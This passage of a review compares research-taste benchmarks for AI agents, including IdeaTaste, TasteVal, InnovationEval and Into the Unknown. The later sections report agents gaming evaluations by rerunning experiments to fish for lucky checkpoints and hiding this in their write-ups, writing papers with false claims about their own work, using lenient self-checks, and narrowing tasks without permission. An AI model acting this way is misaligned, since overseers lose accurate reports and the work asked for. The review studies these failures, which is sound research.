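the number of shared references divided by the number of different references in the two lists together. Two documents with 40 references each, 12 of them shared, have a similarity of 12/68, or about 18%.

Another model checked whether a proposal and a paper agreed on the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Each part had a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that matched another human paper on that part, so rarer matches counted for more. In machine-learning systems, 43% of papers shared a motivation with another paper but only 4% shared an approach, so a matching approach counted almost four times as much as a matching motivation.

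On average, the proposals reached 26% of the human level for references and 18% for ideas. The human level is how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. Two of the models wrote larger sets, with up to one proposal per human paper, but their scores leveled off far below the human level.

The results also give reason to doubt that matching human papers requires taste. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, yet human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. Researchers writing in 2026 could also react to that year's new models and results, which the agents could not see. And a good idea that nobody pursued scores no better than a bad one. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) has a related bias because it ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, which favors methods that many other researchers can use immediately.

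Zhong and colleagues checked whether the unmatched proposals were good ideas that people had overlooked. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which was which.

| Mean score out of 100 | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 |

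AI proposals that matched a human paper scored 15 points lower than the papers on expected success, and those without a match scored 26 points lower. The unmatched proposals were therefore mostly weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked. But the papers had an advantage on expected success, because people tend to publish ideas that worked, while nobody had tried the proposals. The reviewers also recognized 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so the review was not very blind.

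In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the directions a research community pursues but not the concrete approaches it takes. SnyderBench suggests the opposite, since its models produced good designs but weaker questions. The detailed figures in *IdeaTaste* only partly support its conclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly fell further below the human level on approaches than on problems, but Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human level on both. Most problems also have several good approaches, and even human papers rarely share one. SnyderBench is better evidence about designs because its graders judged their quality directly and its models were stronger, although it covers political science, which may be a poor guide to machine learning.

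### Narrow ideas without a long run

Agents also tend to propose similar ideas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They used GPT-5.4 and four smaller open models in five scaffolds. Each run started with five related papers and an instruction to propose something new.

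Tang and Yang turned every idea into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the distance between two ideas as 1 − cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between their vectors. The average distance between AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, against 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were about 7.5% closer together. The AI ideas were also closer to the five starting papers, at a distance of 0.322, against 0.410 for later human papers that cited one of the five. This comparison is less fair, because people often cite a paper for its data or methods and then study something else.

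The simplest of the five scaffolds asked for an idea in a single response, and its average distance was 0.546. In the other scaffolds, models criticized, revised or debated their ideas, and the averages were between 0.541 and 0.570. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five models, had the narrowest range of ideas, at 0.518. Models evidently produce similar ideas even without long work. A shared preference for certain ideas could also explain why the ResearchGym agents all chose the same basic method on one project.

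About 90% of the ideas contained a method that was not in the starting papers, but only 10.5% contained a new research question. This fits the weak problem choice in SnyderBench, although giving an agent five papers on one topic may reasonably imply that it should keep their question. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, also found that models' ideas repeatedly address certain kinds of research opportunity, while human papers vary more.

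A narrow range of ideas would be harmless if they were the best ones. Tang and Yang estimated each idea's impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. GPT-5.4's ideas scored about as high as later human papers, and the other models' ideas scored lower. But the estimate is very rough. For human papers, its correlation with actual citations was only 0.155.

### Running every proposed experiment

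In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026. Each model proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team of copies. It set a threshold for each result, estimated the probability of passing it, and ranked the five experiments. Another agent then ran every proposed experiment, each in at most 45 minutes on one GPU, and three models judged the results.

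The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol accounted for about two thirds of these 73. Most of the other experiments checked the paper's claims or took an obvious next step.

The agents were worse at picking their best experiment. Their first choice was also the judges' favorite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment an agent wrote down first was the judges' favorite about as often, and the agents tended to rank experiments in the order they had written them. They usually wrote the obvious ones first. On one paper, all eight runs of the four larger models began with the same check of a correctness argument.

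The agents did better at predicting results. Kanke scored each forecast by (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it did not. The average of these scores is called the Brier score, and lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based on how often other experiments had passed. The agents therefore had some idea of how an experiment would turn out, but this did not clearly help them decide which one was most worth running.

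Kanke also tested whether an agent's earlier work affected its judgment. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five descriptions, made forecasts and rankings about as good as those of the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. The agent's accumulated context therefore had no measurable effect on its choices. These sessions are much shorter than a six-day project, though, so an effect could still appear in longer work.

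These results have no human baseline, so human researchers might also pick the best of five experiments only 38% of the time. Models made all the judgments of value, and two of the three judges were also being tested. The agents also knew that every experiment would run regardless of their choice, so they had little reason to rank carefully.

### What short tests mean for the three views

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the long-task view, that models judge well until a long project degrades their judgment. A weaker form could still be true, that models start with mediocre judgment and long work makes it worse. SnyderBench gives this some support. Models released in 2026 wrote convincing study designs in a single attempt, yet Opus 4.8, released that May, ran experiments that were too small or possibly circular when it had six days in the shadow evaluations. The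 long project may have made its designs worse, or describing a convincing study may be easier than running one.

People who think agents lack judgment can point to weaknesses in single responses, where lost context is not a plausible cause. Their case is strongest for problem choice, because models that design good studies still propose less interesting questions. But the human graders also agreed least about problem choice, so it's hard to tell poor judgment from unusual preferences. TASTE also predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best models may no longer score near chance on it.

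The third view, that taste is itself a long-horizon ability, fits TASTE well. A model can read a proposal in seconds, but the project would take four months, so a short test removes the earlier work without shortening the evidence delay. The researchers disagreed with each other most often about predictions of how a project would turn out, such as how widely a technique would work. In rTaste, results arrived within an hour, but the agents still had trouble choosing, which suggests that evidence delay is not the only problem. A supporter of the third view could reply that a small experiment is valuable because of the larger study it leads to, and nobody has run those studies yet.

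Short tests also leave out the judgments an agent makes from its own results. Researchers seldom carry an idea through unchanged. When a small trial gives an unexpected result, they have to decide whether the idea or the trial was at fault. The agents in the shadow evaluations made some of their worst decisions at this point, when they treated a weak first experiment as conclusive. An agent that chooses poorly from five written proposals might still do good research if it learned quickly from failed experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this ability in long runs on fixed problems.

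## How models choose experiments when another agent does the coding

TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests models on a long project without requiring them to program. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what the results mean, while a second agent, the coder, writes and runs the code. The coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the tested model's own programming skill doesn't affect how well it does.

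### How the two agents work together

The tested model starts with a description of the problem, a training set, and a validation set for checking progress. It describes an experiment in words, and the coder carries it out on a single H100, an Nvidia GPU. The coder returns a report with the validation score, and the model decides what to try next. The model can search the web, keep notes, watch the training curves and cancel an experiment that is going badly. It can't run experiments itself or read the coder's code.

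Opus 4.8 is a fairly good researcher, so as the coder it might improve a poor design without saying so. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore instruct it to carry out each experiment description exactly and to return any that lack important details. One monitoring model rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code. Another sends back reports in which the coder interprets a result or suggests a next step.

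Each run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of clock time, whichever comes first. Thinking while the GPU is idle uses only clock time. The median run lasted 48 hours. The final score comes from a hidden test set.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models can't learn the solutions. The tasks include choosing data for training a language model, predicting human preferences, and making models resist prompts designed to cause bad behavior. In a similar task that they decided not to use, the researcher has to select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error across the languages. German has 1.2 billion tokens and Zulu only 12 million, so an equal share for each language would mean repeating the Zulu text more than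 four times. The researcher has to find out whether that helps, and how strictly to filter out spam and menus.

For comparison, 24 human experts directed the same coder under the same limits. They had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had research experience related to their tasks. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting, and none could use AI to design or interpret experiments. The expert baseline for each task is the best attempt among an average of three experts, so it is harder to beat than a typical expert's result.

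### Measuring judgment in GPU-hours

The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much GPU time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = *T*(expert, *s*) / *T*(model, *s*),

where *s* is the lower of the two final scores. The stronger run's time is the number of GPU-hours it took to reach *s*, and the weaker run's time is its whole budget. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, while the model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes with 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2x. If a different model finished with a score that the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25x.

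Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of these figures, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average out to 1x. Comparing models directly with the experts works badly when their levels are far apart, so they compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the human scale.

They also report a performance multiplier, which ignores speed. It puts the final score on a scale where a simple starting solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1. In the first example, the multiplier would be 1.5.

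The two measures can differ a lot, because progress usually slows during a project. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1 after 40. A model that scores 1 after 20 hours has a compute multiplier of 2x, although its score is only about 5% higher than the expert's at that point.

### The best model beats the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models, with six runs per task. The table shows some of them at their highest reasoning settings.

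| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
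| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose entire interval lies above the expert baseline. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary by orders of magnitude across them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but its multiplier is about the same, 2.25x, when all comparisons use only the other seven. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

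The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Performance multipliers have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. The models may have reached a range of scores in which the experts improved slowly, so that each small gain in score now saves many GPU-hours. The compute multiplier would then grow faster even if the models' results kept improving at the same rate. The recent doubling time becomes longer when Jaffe and Sherburn count only the early part of each run, which fits this explanation. But the final scores may have accelerated a little too. The strongest sign of a change in their trend also falls in December 2025, and eight tasks are too few to rule out an acceleration.

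### How the models use their experiments

Newer models keep finding improvements for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often just adjusted the settings of their first working solution. GPT-5 also stopped improving early in ResearchGym, where it did its own coding. Since it plateaus whether or not it has to code, programming is probably not the main reason. The newer models may have more good ideas or keep better track of what they have already tried.

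Models are still worse than experts at judging whether a result is significant. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied across repeats of the same training run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had little basis for telling a real gain from luck.

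This is a weakness in experimental taste that coding ability can't explain. Lost context is also an unlikely cause, because the experts measured the noise at the start, when a model has almost no history to lose. The mistake may have hurt Fable 5.1's results only slightly here, since Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have low-noise scores. The same habit would do more harm in the shadow evaluations, where experiments were often too small to detect an effect reliably.

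The experts also worked in smaller steps, proposing about 49 experiments per run and usually changing one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 proposed about 24 and often put several training runs into one experiment. Experts canceled five experiments per run on average, while Fable canceled fewer than one, usually because of a bug rather than because the idea looked unpromising.

None of the models invented a method. Fable 5.0 searched the literature for precedents to 540 final submissions and sorted the submissions by how much was new. Most submissions from weaker runs followed a known recipe, while those from stronger runs mostly combined several published components. A few submissions changed the structure of a component, which was rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. Every structural component in the submissions already existed in the literature, as did every one in about 1,600 experiments from the best tenth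 of runs.

The experts didn't invent new methods either. Of their final submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a published component. Forty GPU-hours may be too little to develop a new method, or these tasks may not reward it. The lack of new methods therefore limits what TasteVal can show about original research, but it isn't evidence that the models are worse than the experts.

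### When one model does both jobs

Hiding the code could have made the models look worse than they are, because researchers often learn something from the logs. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 choose the experiments and also write and run the code on all eight tasks, under the same limits and again with six runs per task.

Opus 4.8's compute multiplier was 0.80x when it did its own coding and 0.84x when a separate copy did the coding. This is evidence against the idea that programming and debugging impair an agent's judgment. If they did, Opus 4.8 should have chosen much better experiments once it no longer had to code.

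The comparison can't exclude a moderate effect. The estimated efficiency ratio between the two setups is 1.05, but its 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could have made Opus 4.8 anywhere from 31% less efficient to 67% more efficient. Two effects could also have canceled out, because doing its own coding may have filled the model's context with distracting detail while giving it useful information about why an experiment failed. When the model did its own coding, it also made about three times as many training runs as in the split setup, scored its work about half as often, and was slightly more likely to pursue chance improvements in the validation score.

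Opus 4.8 is also a strong programmer, and in the split setup it handed the coding to another copy of itself. A model that codes badly would have more to gain from the split. Running the same test with GPT-5 would show whether coding was holding back older agents.

In the shadow evaluations, agents based on Opus 4.8 wrote two papers that experts rejected. But when Opus 4.8 worked as a single agent in TasteVal, it did all its own coding for up to five days and came close to the best experts. So a long run with a heavy coding load is not enough to make its research bad. The shadow evaluations differed in other ways, above all because the agents had a broad question and no score to track their progress.

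Jaffe and Sherburn did not test the experts without the split, which may have hindered people more than models. Experts asked about the coder's progress a median of 28 times per run, compared with 4 for the models that asked at all. The monitor rejected more than five of an expert's descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague. Rejections used no GPU time and became rarer with practice, but people who normally write their own code might have done better with access to the code. Part of Opus 5.5's lead could then come from being better at delegating.

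### When the score is hidden

In TasteVal, the model normally gets feedback on its performance after each scored experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks to find out how much the models depended on this feedback. In these versions, the model did not have the validation set, its scores or the scoring program. It had to guess what a hidden score measured and build its own test.

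| Model, on the same four tasks | With the score | Without the score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12x | 0.54x | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14x | 0.057x | 40% |

The length of the run, the coder and the GPU budget stayed the same, so none of them can explain the drop. The models also had to judge what counts as progress. Opus 5.0 often built its test from public data that resembled the hidden data it expected. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its own training data, and its scores on that part were often a poor predictor of its score on the hidden data. This difference in experimental taste appears early in a project because an agent needs a test before it can compare methods.

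Less information could also explain the drop, apart from any poor judgment, because even a perfect researcher would need more GPU time without it. The experts never tried the messy versions, so the multipliers compare a model without the score to a person who had it. If the experts' efficiency also fell by half on those versions, the models would do as well relative to the experts as before.

A regular score also helps an agent stay coherent. An agent that has forgotten why it chose a method can still look up which method scored highest and continue from there. Without a trustworthy score, it has to remember or reconstruct its reasons. The drop on the messy versions could therefore reflect weak long-horizon coherence as well as weak taste. If lost context caused much of the drop, a fresh copy of the model given an accurate summary should regain some of the lost performance.

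The effect is also uncertain. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the interval for the share of its efficiency that Opus 5.0 kept runs from 19% to 104%. If the estimate is right, hiding the score lowered efficiency by about as much as three months of recent progress raised it. Opus 5.0 was about 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score and 9.5 times as efficient without it, so at least in this pair, the improvement was not limited to following a score.

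### Does judgment get worse during a run?

In TasteVal, another agent does the coding, but the tested model still has to keep track, over about two days, of which ideas it has tried and why. Several of the results bear on whether it had trouble staying coherent.

Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers as if every run had ended earlier. At every cutoff from 10 to 40 GPU-hours, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0x and 2.4x, and Fable 5.1's between 1.6x and 2.0x. If a model lost track of its work after 10 hours, it would stall while the expert kept improving, and its multiplier would fall. The best models kept their lead, so their judgment did not get noticeably worse relative to the experts' over this period.

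Preliminary tests also suggest that memory was not a serious limit. Models with context windows of up to a million tokens did no worse when Jaffe and Sherburn limited them to 200,000. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the older models o1 and o3 a simpler scaffold, in which the models saw the task and the previous results at every turn and only had to propose the next experiment. This spared them most of the work of managing a long run, but they did no better than in the standard scaffold. Jaffe and Sherburn give no figures for either test, so small differences remain possible.

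These results apply to a project that is unusually easy to keep track of. The goal never changes, only one experiment runs at a time, and the model can reread a saved report on every finished experiment. Salle and colleagues found that agents recover well from compaction under such conditions, so the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

### More time to think

More reasoning clearly helped in TasteVal. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 0.58x at low effort, 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at the maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a scaffold that required the model to produce at least 200,000 tokens before it could wait idly for an experiment to finish. The scaffold made the model an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as it was at the maximum setting and cost 53% more, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no benefit. With the scaffold, the model searched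 the literature more widely and often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment.

The same scaffold provides some evidence about whether accumulated context harms the model's judgment. Writing up to 200,000 tokens in a single experiment would fill the model's whole context window, so the run probably went through many compactions. If long histories seriously damaged its judgment, forcing it to write so much should have made its research worse.

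Reasoning has produced smaller or less consistent gains on tests where the model makes a single choice. In TASTE, only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, and in Taste-Bench, more reasoning made little difference overall.

The most likely explanation is that a model in TasteVal can use its reasoning to get new information. It can think of a better experiment, run it and consider the result, and it can do this more than 20 times in a run. In Taste-Bench, it has to choose from a fixed record, and more reasoning can't reveal what happens next. Models that share a preference for the wrong kind of proposal, as in TASTE, might also keep that preference when they reason for longer.

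The scoring makes the difference look larger. TasteVal doesn't count reasoning against the model, and its continuous score can capture small improvements that right-or-wrong scoring misses. The three tests also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

### Predicting a result before running it

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result can save the GPU time needed to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models' ability to make these predictions separately, using 1,173 experiments from earlier runs on four tasks. They gave a model the task, the proposed experiment and the scores of previous experiments in the same run, then had it predict the validation score.

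They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If scores had typically changed by 0.02 and a prediction was off by 0.01, the scaled error was 0.5. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating the same training gives slightly different results.

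The best models have closed about half of this gap, but the error has fallen by only about 0.05 per year since GPT-4 Turbo. At this rate, models would close 90% of the gap in October 2030. Better foresight is therefore probably not the main reason the compute multiplier has grown so rapidly. Models may have improved more at thinking of useful experiments and building on the results.

Prediction is a short task with no run for the model to manage, so slow progress on it can't come from difficulty staying coherent over long tasks. The slow progress fits the view that taste depends on forecasting and that forecasting is hard to learn. But the two rates of progress are measured on different scales, and a small improvement in prediction could save a lot of GPU time if it prevented the failures that waste the most.

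### Is this research or metric optimization?

TasteVal gives the model a problem and a number to improve. Critics of such tests doubt that doing this well amounts to research taste. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post that raises this objection, calls such problems "number-go-up tasks". It supports building more benchmarks of this kind, but points out that automating the tasks would not automate research, because people would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and why.

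Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They describe the progress so far as "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptations of known methods. They warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas. Chen and colleagues also found that agents could beat experienced researchers when benchmarks defined success, so the pattern is not limited to TasteVal.

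Improving a score still takes judgment. The best models outperformed the experts while proposing about half as many experiments, although each could contain several training runs. They had to decide which known methods to combine and what to do when a combination failed. Much ordinary machine-learning research is this kind of work, and experts with relevant experience faced the same tasks.

The more serious problem is that broad knowledge could partly substitute for judgment. A model has read far more papers than an expert can in 16 hours, and successful submissions mostly combined published components. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to choose problems that couldn't be solved by simply transferring a known solution, but a model that remembered more promising components would still need fewer experiments. One way to test this would be to give the experts a good AI-written survey of possible methods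 and see how much of the models' lead remained.

TasteVal also doesn't test problem choice, since the models had no say in what they studied. Hall and Myers still describe its growth rate as applying to AI's ability to "self-direct research". In their own benchmark, recent models wrote better study designs than questions, which is a reason to treat choosing a problem and designing a study as separate skills. Models in TasteVal soon learn whether an idea worked, because scoring usually takes under 10 minutes and every experiment fits on one GPU. Choosing well could be much harder when the evidence takes months to arrive.

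These omissions matter for forecasts of AI progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI could speed up its own development, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, partly because it assumes that problem choice improves as fast as experimental taste. If problem choice improves more slowly, better experiments will speed up research less than the model predicts.

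### Comparing the growth with time horizons

The recent doubling time of 3.0 months is close to the 3.6 months that Faisal reports for METR's time horizons, and well within its margin of error. This similarity is not enough to conclude that taste and the ability to handle long tasks are the same thing, or that one drives the other.

But the match depends on how one measures taste. Final scores from the same runs double every 14.6 months, about four times as slowly as METR's horizons. Neither scale is obviously the natural one. Doubling the compute multiplier means reaching a given score in half the GPU time, while doubling the time horizon means completing tasks twice as long. Equal rates on such different scales could easily be a coincidence. The match is also recent. Before December 2025, horizons doubled almost twice a year, while the compute multiplier took an estimated 14 months to double.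 The interval for that estimate, 6.6 to 54 months, is too wide to be sure that the rates differed.

Even a close match over many years would be weak evidence of a common cause, because many separate abilities improve together as companies train stronger models, whether or not improving one helps another. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier rises with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Time horizons also rise with general capability.

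The compute multiplier has also started to grow faster relative to general capability. It doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. This could be because training is aimed more directly at research, or because a point on the index now represents a different amount of capability.

Individual models are more informative than the overall trends. If the two abilities are closely linked, a model with an unusually long time horizon for its release date should also have an unusually high compute multiplier. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 don't fit this prediction well. Opus 4.5's horizon was about 5 hours, more than twice GPT-5's, but both had a multiplier of 0.12x. Opus 4.6 improved on both measures, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a multiplier of 0.40x. Three models with such wide intervals are too little evidence to show whether the abilities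 are closely linked, but researchers could make the same comparison for all the models that have taken both tests.

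## How agents perform when they are given the right idea

In TasteVal, the tested model makes the decisions and another agent writes the code. Researchers can also do the reverse by giving an agent a good idea and leaving everything else to it. If poor judgment is the only obstacle, the agent should then succeed much more often, as the weak chooser did in the opening example, where its successes rose from 20 in 100 projects to 80.

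To test how agents perform when given the right idea, an evaluator needs an idea that has already worked, or at least one that an expert in the field believes in. Of two studies from October 2026, one used an idea that had already worked and the other used one that an expert believed in.

### Rediscovering a published method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can discover a new machine-learning technique by itself. They chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agent started from a strong older method and had to develop a better one. Its score is its improvement over the older method as a percentage of SDPO's improvement, so 0% means no progress and 100% means it matched SDPO.

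GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, which is 75 times the TasteVal budget, or about four months on a single GPU. They had to think of an idea, implement it, analyze the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training considerably, and some of its score came from chance. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye estimate that it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

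The 15% compares Sol with SDPO, an idea that worked well enough to publish, so it doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. Many people who try to beat a strong method get nowhere. A fairer human baseline would be several experts starting from the same code with the same budget. InnovationEval also covers only this one problem so far.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best ones. If scores for a useless change have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck. Both models knew this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described at length new mechanisms that had little effect,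 and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those mechanisms.

In TasteVal, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it couldn't tell a real gain from luck. But here the models understood the role of luck and exploited it. Owen and Bye can't say whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. If it was cheating, the three views don't fully explain the failure, because a model that only tries to look successful may stop looking for a better idea even if it could find one.

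### When the model already knew the answer

By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both showed signs of having memorized its details, so they didn't have to invent the method themselves.

Astra got the highest score of any model with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but did not mention the method in its submission. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments with negative results. It presented another change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score. Neither model matched the original paper's results.

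Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short of SDPO's result. This is the cleanest comparison of the three because the same model had already tried the problem without help. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does coming up with them.

The evidence from the newer models is harder to interpret. Astra is a stronger model than Sol, so it might have scored higher even if it had memorized nothing. A model may also have memorized a paper's main idea but not the settings that made it work. The task also required a new technique, which discouraged faithful copying of a known one.

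Fable 5.1's decision to give up on SDPO was probably a mistake of judgment. When a published method fails for someone else, the cause is often a bug or a bad setting. Suppose the model should start out 90% confident that SDPO works in this setting, and that an attempt shows no gain 60% of the time if the method works and 95% of the time if it doesn't. After three negative results, the odds in favor of the method are 9 × (0.60/0.95)³ ≈ 2.3 to 1, so the model should still be about 69% confident. It should be even more confident if the three attempts shared code, because a single bug could have caused all three failures.

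An agent that is given an idea no longer has to choose a direction, but it still needs research taste to decide what a disappointing result means.

### Directions from working scientists

*Into the Unknown* covers 15 problems instead of one. Welleck and colleagues got each direction by asking a scientist how to follow up one of the scientist's own papers. The nine agents produced 135 papers, none of which met all the scientists' conditions.

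The agents received the original paper with its code and data, the direction to pursue, the background knowledge it required and a full list of the conditions for success. They had no time limit, and six of the projects came with eight powerful GPUs. If an agent stopped early, the team relaunched it up to five times and had it check whether its work was complete.

Some of the directions were to find a better method, such as a faster way to choose measurements in automated experiments. About half were more exploratory. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists had chosen this question but left much of the experimental taste to the agent, which had to work out what experiments would answer it.

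Welleck and colleagues judged whether each paper was honest, was complete and met the scientist's standard of success. The table shows five of the nine agents.

| Agent | Honest papers (of 15) | Complete papers (of 15) | Papers that met the scientist's standard | Average share of the direction's conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
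| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

The zeros make the agents look worse than the last column does, because a paper had to meet every condition to pass. If a project had 30 independent conditions and an agent met each one 84% of the time, the agent would meet all 30 in only 0.84³⁰ ≈ 0.5% of its papers. Some of the conditions were about record-keeping. Required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, while only 83 submissions missed the scientific targets. When the team required papers to meet just 90% of the success conditions, four of Astra's papers passed, as did three each from Opus 5.5 and Sol.

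The 114 papers that failed the honesty check are harder to excuse, because an agent doesn't need good taste to avoid false claims about its own work. Of these papers, 90 didn't match their own code, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed.

GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, which got the best marks. It may have favored its own work, although it applied conditions that the scientists had reviewed and edited. A more basic limitation is that nobody had tried these directions before, so a scientist could be wrong that a follow-up was promising, and even a perfect researcher might then miss the target. InnovationEval doesn't have this problem, because SDPO was already known to work.

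### Lenient checks and abandoned goals

Welleck and colleagues read the logs of 64 randomly chosen runs to find out why the agents fell short. In 58 of them, the agent checked its work too leniently. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. Many runs had more than one of these faults.

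In one of Fable 5's runs, a lenient check hid a small slip. The agent planned to test four types of model at two sizes, but the script that launched the experiments included only one size. The agent then wrote a program to check that everything had run, and based it on the script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, though four planned experiments had never started. The agent trusted this report in its later reviews.

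This is a failure to stay coherent over a long task, since the agent's later work no longer matched its plan. Better taste in choosing experiments wouldn't have helped, because the plan already contained the right ones. A fresh agent given the original plan might have noticed the mismatch, but one given only the checking program would probably have trusted it too.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem in a project on modeling the forces between atoms. Its method beat the older one when trained on 80% of the data but lost when trained on all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it also did worse on all three materials set aside for testing, then wrote the paper around these results. The agent had not forgotten its goal, so lost context is an unlikely cause. It may have run out of ideas, or wrongly judged that a different approach wasn't worth trying.

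It is unclear whether the agents were using good judgment when they narrowed their projects without authorization. Good researchers often shrink a project that has become too ambitious, but these agents had no deadline, and the scientists had stated exactly what they wanted.

Longer runs did not produce better papers. When Welleck and colleagues compared different agents on the same problem, the agents that ran longer met fewer of the scientists' conditions. Somers' D, which is 1 if the longer run always does better and −1 if it always does worse, was −0.32 (95% interval −0.45 to −0.19). But the slowest agents were also among the weakest, which probably explains much of the difference. When the team compared the same agent's work on different problems, running time had no clear association with the results (Somers' D −0.06, interval −0.26 to 0.14).

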